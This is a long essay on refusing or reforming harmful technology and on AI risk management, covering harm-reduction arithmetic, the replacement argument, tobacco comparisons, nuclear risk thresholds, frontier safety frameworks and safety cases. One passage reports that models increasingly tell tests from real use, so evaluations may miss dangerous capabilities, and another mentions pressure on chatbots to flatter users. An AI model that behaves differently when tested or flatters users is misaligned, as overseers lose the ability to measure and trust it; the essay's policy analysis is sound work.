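Barabas worries more broadly about what the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore calls "reformist reforms", which appear to improve a harmful system while extending its reach. One of Barabas's examples is LEO Technologies, which sells software that transcribes prisoners' phone calls and searches them for keywords. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company promoted it as a way to protect prisoners' health. It then reported threats, including a prisoner's supposed remark that inmates would cough on guards. Better transcription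 would have made this surveillance more accurate, but it would not have helped anyone get tested or see a doctor.

She extends refusal to research as well. A government official suggested that her team use court data to study the electronic monitoring of defendants. The team declined after an organiser warned that court records leave out much of what matters. A widely cited earlier study used 122 background variables, none of which covered employment or access to housing. Barabas also doubts that proof of harm persuades officials. That doubt is in tension with her own project, because a tool that measures judges' unlawful detentions is also an attempt to prove harm with numbers. And if researchers refused every flawed study, the only figures would come from the people who run the system.

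Refusal is far riskier for some people than for others. Barabas notes that a Google engineer has more influence and less to lose than someone paid by the hour to enter data, and that defendants usually can't refuse. She therefore wants privileged researchers to refuse in solidarity with them. In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias point out that discussions of refusal often take the standpoint of designers and policymakers, and they develop a framework that starts from the people whose data is collected.

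*Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower* (McFadden and Alvarez, 2024) takes a more radical position. McFadden and Alvarez define reform as improving things while keeping the world as it is, and abolition as reimagining the world. They side with abolition because they believe that people in power make small concessions to keep that power. As an example of safety work that itself does harm, they cite OpenAI's use of outsourced Kenyan workers, paid $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT "less toxic." A company that counts only harm to its users will miss the harm to these workers.

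McFadden and Alvarez want to abolish capitalism, patriarchy, racism and other systems of oppression, but this goal gives an engineer little help in deciding which products to refuse. If every technology built under capitalism upholds it, the same objection applies to a hearing aid and a police camera. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) quotes Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer and organiser, on prisons, and her test is more usable. She says abolition requires people to shrink the system as far as they can now, even while they lack the power to end it. By that test, an abolitionist could support a reform that sends fewer people to jail and oppose one that makes jails run more smoothly.

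### Six complaints about "responsible" use

The clearest recent defence of refusal by users is *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, a newsletter by the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026). They call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognise the harms of AI but still want to leave room for responsible use, and they list six problems that tend to come up when someone defends this position.

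*Defensiveness* is when users hear criticism of a system as an accusation that they are bad people. Bender and Muldowney say they object to the systems and the companies behind them, and a careful user can accept this. *Tone policing* is the claim that blunt criticism will turn others away. Bender and Muldowney suspect this is a way of saying "This makes me uncomfortable". They may be right about the speaker's feelings, but bluntness could still put people off.

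They use *righteousness* for the argument that AI will help vulnerable people, for example by making health advice easier to get. They reply that a real need doesn't make the proposed solution effective or worth its drawbacks. This is correct, so a defender has to name the need and show that the tool meets it, as Harihareswara tried to do. *Whataboutism* is dismissing concern about data centres because the critic eats meat or takes flights. This is worthless as an accusation of hypocrisy, but it is reasonable to compare the environmental impact of using AI with that of other activities if the aim is to find where cutting back would help most.

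*Wishcasting* means citing scientific results from other fields that were marketed as the work of "AI", and asking how anyone could oppose AI. Bender and Muldowney object that the word "AI" lumps together different technologies and that press coverage often hides which one the scientists used. A defender can answer by naming the system. The objection fails if it was a general-purpose language model, but a result from a specialised program is little evidence about chatbots.

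The hardest complaint to answer is about *exceptionalism*, the belief that AI is dangerous for people in general but that one's own use is safe. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know this, since someone who is losing a skill may also be losing the ability to notice. A careful user can partly answer this with outside checks, such as comparing a summary with the recording or asking a colleague to review the work. But Bender and Muldowney also object that people who talk up their own careful use set a risky example, and private checking doesn't prevent others from copying the use without the checks.

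Their solution is to stop treating "AI" as one thing. Software that turns images of text into machine-readable text, for instance, is useful to researchers and journalists and existed long before chatbots, so its value doesn't justify generative AI. They also ask people to examine their own values. A journalist should ask what the tool can do that existing methods can't, whether the result outweighs the ethical problems, and what evidence shows that it works.

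A newsroom could answer these questions honestly and still decide to use a language model for one task, which would be responsible use even if nobody called it that. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the companies, since Bender and Muldowney think that calling the companies' products "not all bad" helps the companies push AI into every part of life. The strength of that objection depends on how much such talk increases use.

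### A worked example

Public health researchers also calculate total harm by multiplying harm per use by the number of uses. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a 2001 report on tobacco, credits the equation to the drug policy scholars MacCoun and Reuter, who separate the number of users from how much each one uses. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, had already treated reducing average harm per use and reducing total harm as separate policies.

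The equation first supported an argument about drug policy. A public health working group quoted by the psychologist Marlatt in *Harm Reduction* complained that policy had concentrated on reducing use and should pay more attention to the harm done by each use. Critics of responsible AI make the opposite complaint, that companies work on reducing the harm done by each use and never consider reducing use.

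Suppose people use an AI product a million times a year, and 1% of uses harm someone. The company that makes it adds safeguards that halve the rate and advertises the product as responsible. The table shows what happens at different levels of use, and if the company instead leaves the market to a rival.

| Case | Uses | Harm per use | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
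| Safeguards, same use | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Safeguards, use doubles | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Safeguards, use rises to 2.5 million | 2,500,000 | 0.5% | 12,500 |
| Company abstains, careless rival | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Company abstains, average rival | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The safeguards prevent 5,000 harms if use stays the same. If use doubles, total harms return to their original level, and at 2.5 million uses the safer product causes 2,500 more harms than the original did. This increase counts against the safeguards only if the "responsible" label caused the growth in use. If use would have risen to 2.5 million anyway, the product without safeguards would have caused 25,000 harms, and the safeguards would have prevented half of them.

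The National Academies describe three ways a less harmful activity can attract more people: people who would have stayed away start, people who would have stopped continue, and people who had stopped return. All three could happen with AI. An employer might buy its first hiring tool because an auditor approved it, or a school about to drop a chatbot might keep it after the company adds an age limit.

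### The replacement argument

The last two rows of the table add the replacement argument, the claim that if one company abstains, a less careful one will take its place. If the rival has a million uses and harms someone in 1.5% of them, abstaining leads to 15,000 harms, and the careful company does less harm by taking part, even with 2.5 million uses. If the rival's rate is 1%, taking part does more harm than abstaining, and at 1.25% the two choices lead to equal harm.

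This comparison favors the company because it assumes that the rival disappears when the company takes part. If the careless rival instead keeps half its business, it causes 7,500 harms on top of the company's 12,500, and the total of 20,000 is higher than if the company had stayed out. With these numbers, the careful company reduces harm only if it takes more than five-sixths of the rival's business. So a company that uses the replacement argument should be able to show that less careful companies exist and that it takes customers from them.

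People also use the argument to explain why they can't afford to be more careful. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, examine the common belief that competition erodes ethics in this way. In their model, each firm chooses a price *p* and a level of ethical conduct *a*. Producing one unit costs *c*(*a*) and has a social value of *W*(*a*), and the firm gives that value a weight α relative to profit. Buyers respond to a net price *P* = *p* + φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) is the cost to them, in money, of the firm's ethical conduct. It is negative if they like that conduct. In the simplest version, the firm maximises

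[*p* − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*(*P*),

where *D* is the number of units it sells, given what its rivals charge. Replacing *p* with *P* − φ(*a*) gives

[*P* − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*(*P*).

Whatever the net price, the firm does best by choosing the *a* that maximizes α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*). Demand doesn't appear in that expression, so stronger competition doesn't change the choice. Competition makes it more tempting to win customers by cutting corners, but it also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less, and in the model these two effects cancel exactly.

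The result depends on prices being free to move. When prices are fixed, competition makes firms behave worse if buyers prefer the less ethical product, and better if they prefer the more ethical one. A free chatbot plausibly resembles the fixed-price case, since its maker can't lower a price of zero. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, the maker may feel pressure to let it flatter. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that intense competition can push non-profits and unusually ethical firms down to the standard of the least ethical profitable firm, because they can't cut prices further without losing money. This finding supports a careful AI company's claim that it can't maintain higher standards alone, unless the company has large profits.

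In the model, firms judge conduct by its consequences, so two tons of carbon emissions are exactly twice as bad as one. The cancellation doesn't hold in general for people who think some acts are wrong whatever a rival does.

Refusal is also easier to defend when many people refuse together. Prospect describes a campaign that the architect Raphael Sperry began in 2003 to stop other architects from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. The obvious objection was that less humane architects would design them instead. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing these spaces. Such a ban leaves fewer architects to replace those who refuse, though non-members can still take the work. AI engineers have no professional body with comparable influence, so collective refusal would probably have to come from employees acting together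 or from the law. More than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition by 2023, although some later reversed their decisions.

### Harms and wrongs

The table gives every harm the same weight. An irritating recommendation would count as one harm, and so would the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan held for 30 hours after facial recognition software misidentified him. The table also leaves out the product's benefits and who receives them. A more detailed sum could include all of this by weighting each effect.

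Adding weights does not help with people who are treated unjustly but lose nothing. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (DiBerardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment. Radiation therapy guided by an algorithm can damage a patient's body without wronging the patient. An algorithm can also wrong someone without harming them. For example, Company A's algorithm rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group, but the applicant never wanted to work there and happily takes a job at Company B. This wrong would not appear in the table because the applicant was not harmed.

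The distinction also exposes a weakness in the replacement argument. On Feinberg's account, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. DiBerardino and colleagues mention the known problem that such accounts don't count a harm if it prevents a greater one. On this view, a careful company that injures people hasn't harmed them if a careless rival would have injured them more severely. It may still have wronged them, as a thief wrongs a victim whom another thief was about to rob.

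DiBerardino and colleagues conclude that developers should not create a system if they can reasonably expect it to produce a wrong. Taken literally, this rules out too much. Anyone who builds a hiring tool for thousands of employers can expect it to treat some applicant unjustly, and anyone who trains human recruiters can expect the same of them. The rule is more plausible for systems that wrong people as part of their normal operation, such as one that ranks applicants by race. For other systems, developers still have to compare how often and how badly the system wrongs people with what would happen without it.

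### Complicity

A person can be complicit in harm without measurably affecting it. *To Post or Not to Post* (Sætra, 2025) discusses the AI ethicist's dilemma, which Sætra and two co-authors had named in earlier work. The dilemma arises when an ethicist finds that a technology does harm, but the most effective way to tell people is to use that technology. Sætra's example is the social media platform X, where critics of large technology companies promote their work. Their posts bring X traffic and make it look respectable, but if they leave, fewer people hear the criticism. Sætra calls himself a hypocrite for writing about the dilemma while still using X. He stopped using it in mid-2024.

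One ethicist's user account makes almost no difference to a platform with more than 200 million daily users, so by the calculation in the table, nearly everyone would be excused. Sætra draws on the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who criticises theories in which people are responsible only for what they individually change and control. Under such theories, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for harm that millions of people produce together. But if a tiny contribution is enough for complicity, almost everyone who uses a phone is complicit in something, and calling someone complicit no longer distinguishes them from most other people.

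Sætra separates duties, which come with a job, from obligations, which people accept as a matter of conscience. He thinks ethicists have obligations beyond their duties and should act on what they find. They might leave a platform, work against it, or stay and try to change it.

The dilemma is harder for an ethicist who works at an AI company, because they contribute far more than one account and may also be able to change far more. Whether staying is justified depends on what they have managed to change and on whether the company uses their name to reassure the public. They can judge this better if they have decided in advance what would make them resign, as some researchers at AI companies have done, than if they reconsider only after each disappointment.

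### The comparison with tobacco

The tobacco industry is an example of sellers taking up the language of harm reduction. Internal documents suggest that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International adopted the term from the 2001 report on tobacco that contains the equation for total harm, and used it heavily in their corporate messaging. The term offered them a way to resume talks with policymakers, scientists and public health groups, and to improve their reputation. *Modeling the Population Health Impact of Introducing a Modified Risk Tobacco Product*, a paper about Philip Morris International's products, defines harm reduction as a strategy from medicine and social policy and applies it to the company's smokeless alternatives to cigarettes.

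The products can still be useful despite the industry's interest in the term. According to the same paper, about 80% of smokers who try to quit start again within a month. Many of them would be better off with something less dangerous. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites an estimate that for every smoker who switches to snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, 14 to 25 former smokers would have to take it up to cancel the health gain. In the simple equation, this corresponds to a product that removes about 93% to 96% of the harm. The AI product in the table removes half, so one extra use cancels the gain from each use that the safeguards make safer.

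Public health experts disagree about e-cigarettes partly because they focus on different groups. *Why public health people are more worried than excited over e-cigarettes* accepts that e-cigarettes are probably less harmful for smokers who don't want to quit. But that gain has to outweigh the harm to people who never smoked, former smokers, and smokers who meant to quit but switched instead. The same test applies to AI safeguards, which can help existing users while drawing in schools or employers that would otherwise have avoided AI.

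Tobacco is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody can reduce the use of a popular product. Smoking has declined over about 40 years, although the decline has levelled off in many countries. For much of that time, the main strategies were to prevent people from starting and to help smokers quit. Moore and Ogbunu are right that billions of people won't give up AI just because critics tell them to, but governments and health services did more than tell people to stop smoking.

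The comparison also fails because cigarettes have few benefits to offset the disease they cause. *Harm Reduction*, by TobaccoTactics, states that quitting entirely is the best option for smokers and for public health. That isn't true of every use of AI. For example, a hospital that stops using an accurate diagnostic tool may harm its patients.

Researchers also know that snus replaces cigarettes, whose health effects they have measured for decades. But a new chatbot might replace a worse chatbot, a search engine, a conversation with a friend or nothing at all. A company that compares it with the worse chatbot will find that it reduces harm, while a critic who compares it with talking to a friend may find that it increases harm, even if both measure its faults in the same way.

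## Risk management and who decides what risk is acceptable

Comparing a company with a careless rival shows which does less harm, but both may do too much. In aviation and nuclear power, people use risk management to decide how much harm is acceptable. They work out what could go wrong and keep the risk below a stated level. AI companies and lawmakers have adopted much of this process, and critics of responsible AI see many of the same faults in it as in ethics guidelines.

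### The steps

Names and order vary between industries, but the core is much the same:

1. Identify the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
3. Compare the estimate with a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which someone must act.
4. Add safeguards to bring the risk down.
5. Judge the risk that remains.
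6. If it is still too high, stop.

The threshold should follow from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or organisation is willing to bear. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the risk management routine to the most capable AI models and recommends that developers set the tolerance before the final training run. Developers then translate the tolerance into pairs of measurements. One measures danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the other measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. Once the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards have to reach a matching standard. To connect the scores to real harm, developers describe step by step each way the model could lead to disaster and ask experts to estimate the probabilities.

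Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance a year that its model enables an attack on critical infrastructure. Experts estimate that a model with a certain score on the hacking test would bring the chance to 8% without safeguards. Safeguards would then have to remove at least 87.5% of the risk. In general, the share they must remove is at least 1 − *T*/*R*, where *T* is the tolerance and *R* is the risk without safeguards. If the best available safeguards remove only 60%, a risk of 3.2% remains, and the company has to make the model less capable or keep it off the market. But if the company had set its tolerance at 5%, it could release the same model with the same safeguards.

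Whether 1% or 5% is the right tolerance depends on what people would gain from the model and how much danger they are willing to accept, which no hacking test can measure. A company that sets its own tolerance can therefore make almost any model count as acceptable. The company also earns the revenue, while people who never used the model would lose power after an attack on the grid. The risk also grows with the number of companies. If twelve companies each accept a 1% chance a year of causing the same kind of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes it in a given year is about 11%.

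### Rules that expect adoption

Critics think regulators forget the last step, stopping. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023), a law professor at the University of Colorado, examined proposed and existing laws in the United States and the European Union. She found them converging on risk regulation, which mostly means having companies and agencies assess and reduce risks before harm occurs. She argues that legislators chose this approach and could have relied more on bans or lawsuits. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter version of her argument published in Lawfare, she grants that risk regulation seems a good fit in many ways. It's difficult to sue over AI because it can harm many people at once, the cause of the harm is often hard to prove, and some of the harm has yet to happen.

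But risk regulation brings what she calls "policy baggage" from other fields. Regulators who use it typically assume that people will adopt a technology despite its harms, and try to fix the technology so that people can adopt it. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, so it tends to miss others, often those suffered by marginalised people. It can make a political decision look technical, as when a committee of engineers picks 5% rather than 1%. It also rarely compensates anyone, whereas a lawsuit can pay the injured person and bring an unforeseen harm to a court's attention.

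Kaminski's word "typically" matters, because risk management does allow for stopping. The general international standard, ISO 31000, includes "deciding not to start or continue with the activity" among its options, as Siméon Campos points out in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), and the EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright. Her objection is better read as a claim about how risk management is usually practised, and there is some evidence for it in AI companies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies' tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies responded by adding safeguards and releasing the models, rather than by withholding them. That may have been the right decision, and it followed their policies.

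Public authorities do sometimes stop an AI product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model, though the suspension turned out to be temporary. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. The order was not a response to the model exceeding a risk level that anyone had set and published beforehand.

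Kaminski also distinguishes four kinds of risk regulation, which differ in how they hold anyone to account. American agencies developed a heavily quantitative kind between the 1960s and the 1980s. American environmental law uses risk assessment as a form of democratic oversight. A British version directs regulators' limited time to the greatest risks. In the fourth kind, which the NIST framework exemplifies, an organisation manages its own risks, as Microsoft does. An agency that had to defend its threshold for acceptable risk in public would also be using risk management, so showing that companies choose their own thresholds doesn't show that the method is at fault.

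### Starr's thresholds

Nuclear engineers had to decide how much risk was acceptable while the United States was racing the Soviet Union to build weapons. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) use that history to criticize today's AI companies, which also invoke an arms race. Both work at the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf is chief AI scientist. They rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the "Little Boy" bomb and later tried to commercialize nuclear electricity. Starr did not oppose the technology, and he thought President Truman had been right to use the bomb.

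Starr treated the size of a risk as a scientific matter and its acceptability as a public one. He held that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide whether to accept them. He considered it a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts made that decision themselves.

Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability is worse than the one before, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On what he called a societal scale, which adds up expected losses, the two are equal. He thought that autocratic governments and armies tend to use the societal scale because they care most about preserving the regime, and that democracies mix the two. The difference also matters for ordinary software. A benefits algorithm that takes away one claimant's whole income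 does more harm on the individual scale than one that takes a thousandth of the income of each of a thousand claimants.

As an example of a threshold, Khlaaf and West quote Starr's proposal in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). For the risk to the public, he suggested an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Engineers can only estimate a plant's risk from its design, so the wide gap between the two numbers allows for errors in their estimates.

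Starr's abstract contains a slip, which Khlaaf and West reproduce. It equates the target of 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths per million people per year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Starr also calls the target about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. That matches 10⁻⁸ if natural hazards kill one person per million each year, and 0.1 per million if they kill ten.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal between Starr's two numbers. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives it as a yearly risk of early death of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a person living within a mile of a plant, a thousandth of the risk of dying in other accidents. The table converts each level into deaths among a billion people.

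| Level | Deaths per person per year | Deaths per year among a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| US regulator's goal | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 |
| Starr's gloss on his target | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Starr's target | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

Applied to a product with a billion users, Starr's upper bound would permit 100,000 deaths a year, which few people would accept from a chatbot. Starr was not writing about products used by that many people, and fewer live beside reactors. A limit that seems modest for each person can allow an enormous total, so a tolerance for AI would have to cap both the risk to each person and the total number of deaths, and state whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

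The example also doesn't fit well with the argument Khlaaf and West build on it. They present American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation, but Starr, an engineer who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, proposed this one. The regulator's goal is a better precedent because a public body set it. Starr's proposal does answer one of Kaminski's complaints, though. Because the people near a plant bear most of the risk, he wanted them to receive compensating benefits, with the expense counted as an operating cost of the plant. AI companies could in principle owe something similar to the people their products endanger.

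### The charge of safety revisionism

No government or international body has agreed on a risk tolerance for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones that sound the same.

In safety engineering, "safety" refers to what a system does to its surroundings. An international standard defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and West complain that people in AI use the word for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend, or for tests of what a model can do. A model can do exactly what its makers intend and still be dangerous, because the intention may be dangerous or the system may fail in use. Similarly, "red-teaming" in cybersecurity means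 staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model for harmful outputs and then patching the safeguards.

They contrast this looseness with safety integrity levels, a standard scale for systems that must work when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off. A level 1 system may fail between once in 100 and once in ten times it is needed, while a level 4 system may fail no more than once in 10,000. AI companies that claim a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" give no such number, and they often leave "catastrophe" undefined.

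Khlaaf and West also object to testing a model without a specific use in mind. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use. A model's success at puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether an army should let it help choose targets. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. It missed people whose phones were off and children who had none. A test designed for that use would probably have exposed this, but a general benchmark would not. Khlaaf and West add that military and civilian standards influence each other, so weak military tests could later weaken tests for power grids or policing.

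Some people would accept an AI system if it does no worse than the average human doing the same job. Khlaaf and West reject this standard for military systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but choosing between a human analyst and a machine still requires knowing which makes more fatal mistakes.

Their case is strongest where a system is built for a specific task, as in the targeting examples, and weaker where they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system has since found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks on them without human guidance. Testing the capabilities of general models is now clearly useful, though it can't replace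 testing a particular military system.

Khlaaf and West also say that AI technologists want to set the risk tolerance themselves, and that they use fear of China and of extinction to get weapons and other critical systems into use sooner. Their evidence includes newspaper articles by people such as Anthropic's chief executive. The criticism fits some companies but not the whole field of AI safety, part of which has attacked the companies for the same fault.

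### The objection from within AI safety

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first prominent frontier safety framework. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the right protections in place before a model reached the next level. ARC Evals, an organisation that tested AI models, promoted such policies as a template for the industry. Campos, who had been helping to write AI standards alongside risk experts from other industries, published his reply that October under the name simeon_c. He called the policies a nice attempt but said they lacked core parts of basic risk management and let companies oversell what they were doing.

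Campos first complained that the policies set limits on what a model can do without saying how much risk those limits allow. One threshold depended on whether a model would help "the majority of people with any life sciences degree" make a biological weapon. He asked whether helping only a tenth of them would be acceptable. Nobody could answer that without a stated limit on risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. For comparison, the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep serious core damage below once in 10,000 years, and the rate at the best operating plants is about once in a million years.

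He also objected that the policies had no systematic way of looking for dangers that nobody had thought of. The engineers at Chernobyl, he noted, had not believed that the accident was possible. He proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate how much risk Anthropic's policy allowed. He had informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a model at the policy's third danger level would cause human extinction, and heard answers above 1% and as high as 5%. These people were his acquaintances, not a representative sample, so the figures are better evidence of why he was worried than of how large the risk is.

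Campos's objection to what he calls the "white knight clause" is the most relevant to the critique of responsible AI. The clause, which is the replacement argument written into a safety policy, lets a company continue past its own limits if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Campos accepts that some companies are safer than others, but points out that none of them considers itself the irresponsible one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they must stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say that they are preventing a concentration of power. The clause therefore restrains no one, because every company can invoke it, and Campos concludes that no company should decide whether to increase catastrophic risks for everyone else. Anthropic's first policy contained only a weak version of the clause, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's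 RSP v3.0*, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because the risk depends on what all developers do.

The fuller framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025 would have regulators decide what risk is acceptable, through democratically legitimate processes. Their example is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until governments set such limits for AI, Campos and colleagues want each developer to consult the public, publish a risk tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They argue that a company that declines to state a tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is.

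### Scoring the frameworks

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve with the 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues. The researchers, at SaferAI, turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on every criterion and published the scores with supporting quotations and reasons.

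Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. It is hard to argue that the low scores reflect impossible demands, since at least one competitor had already made each of the commitments behind that 54%. The gap was largest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% but a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Companies can adopt governance practices from banks or airlines without any advance in AI research.

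Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Companies said they "may consider" a pause, often without naming the person who could order one. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry while each company follows its own policy. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

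The scores measure what companies' frameworks say, and a company may behave better than its framework or ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring required judgement, though readers can check the published reasons. The criteria came from SaferAI's own proposal, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both that proposal and the study that scored companies against it. A framework could therefore lose points for managing risk differently from the proposal. The finding on risk tolerance seems fairly safe from this problem, because anyone can check that the frameworks don't give a number.

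Several frameworks changed in the following months. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. xAI's received a D, Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's a D−, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's an F. The institute found the frameworks more complete than before, but they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

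These grades can't show whether a company improved on its SaferAI score, because the method and the mix of companies differ. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, although an outside panel assigned the grades. Still, two groups with different methods found the same gaps.

A risk threshold needs more than a number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but noted that the company had not specified what would happen when a model crossed one. Meta was the only company to define its thresholds by real-world outcomes, but reviewers thought it had set the trigger for safeguards too high.

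### The developers' replies

Defenders of the frameworks can say that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for an industry that has had a few years to develop what others built over decades, and even Khlaaf and West expect agreement on tolerances to take years or decades. This excuses an incomplete framework, but it is a weaker excuse for releasing more dangerous models in the meantime, since the industry could also slow down until its risk management catches up.

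Another reply is that nobody can yet reliably quantify some of these risks. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and an expert's guess of 3% can look more scientific than it is. Tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. Campos answers that nuclear engineers faced much the same difficulty in the 1970s, when plant failures were too rare to show how likely they were, and learned to estimate the risk by trying. Campos and colleagues also propose an intermediate step, in which developers describe a disaster in words and set a maximum probability for it, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

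This gives the public something specific to dispute, although the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Uncertainty that large is a reason for a wide margin of the kind Starr proposed. People can still set a tolerance, because it expresses how much risk they will accept and doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous the model is.

Some safety researchers defended scaling policies as a route to stronger measures. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, welcomed campaigns for a pause in AI development but argued that they lacked a coherent policy, and proposed good scaling policies as a concrete first step. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by a researcher who had helped refine the idea, argued more modestly that even early policies create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards aren't ready, but that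 voluntary policies can't replace regulation. By mid-2026 pauses looked less likely, because four leading companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The best reply is probably that published frameworks gave lawmakers something to build on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company's first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and helped inform laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the California and EU rules do rely on company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although it is unclear what would count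 as a violation. In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code, which obliges it to give regulators a framework that meets stated criteria.

The two laws differ in who sets the standards. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break, using vague phrases like "as appropriate". The EU's criteria come from outside the company, which makes evasion harder, but they specify what a framework must contain without setting a public limit on risk.

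Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, concludes that laws built on frameworks reinforce the companies' power to decide which risks are tolerable. Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks the frameworks provide security rather than safety. He uses "security" to mean enforcing a boundary that its owner has drawn, as a locked cabinet keeps a gun from everyone but the gun's owner. Safety means that society will tolerate the risk it faces, which also depends on laws, training and what the owner does with the gun. He accepts that keeping dangerous tools away from a model can reduce real risk. But his conclusion about the law seems too gloomy, because a legislature that has forced companies to publish their limits can later replace those limits with its own, and will know more about the subject by then.

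### The dispute over safety cases

Some developers plan to justify their releases with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries took it up. A safety case for an AI model usually argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain the model if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

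Khlaaf and West accuse Google DeepMind of reversing how safety cases are used. Ordinarily, society's tolerance for risk determines a threshold, and engineers write a safety case to show that the system meets it. DeepMind's framework described using a safety case to set the target for its safeguards, which would let the developer both set the standard and argue that it had met it.

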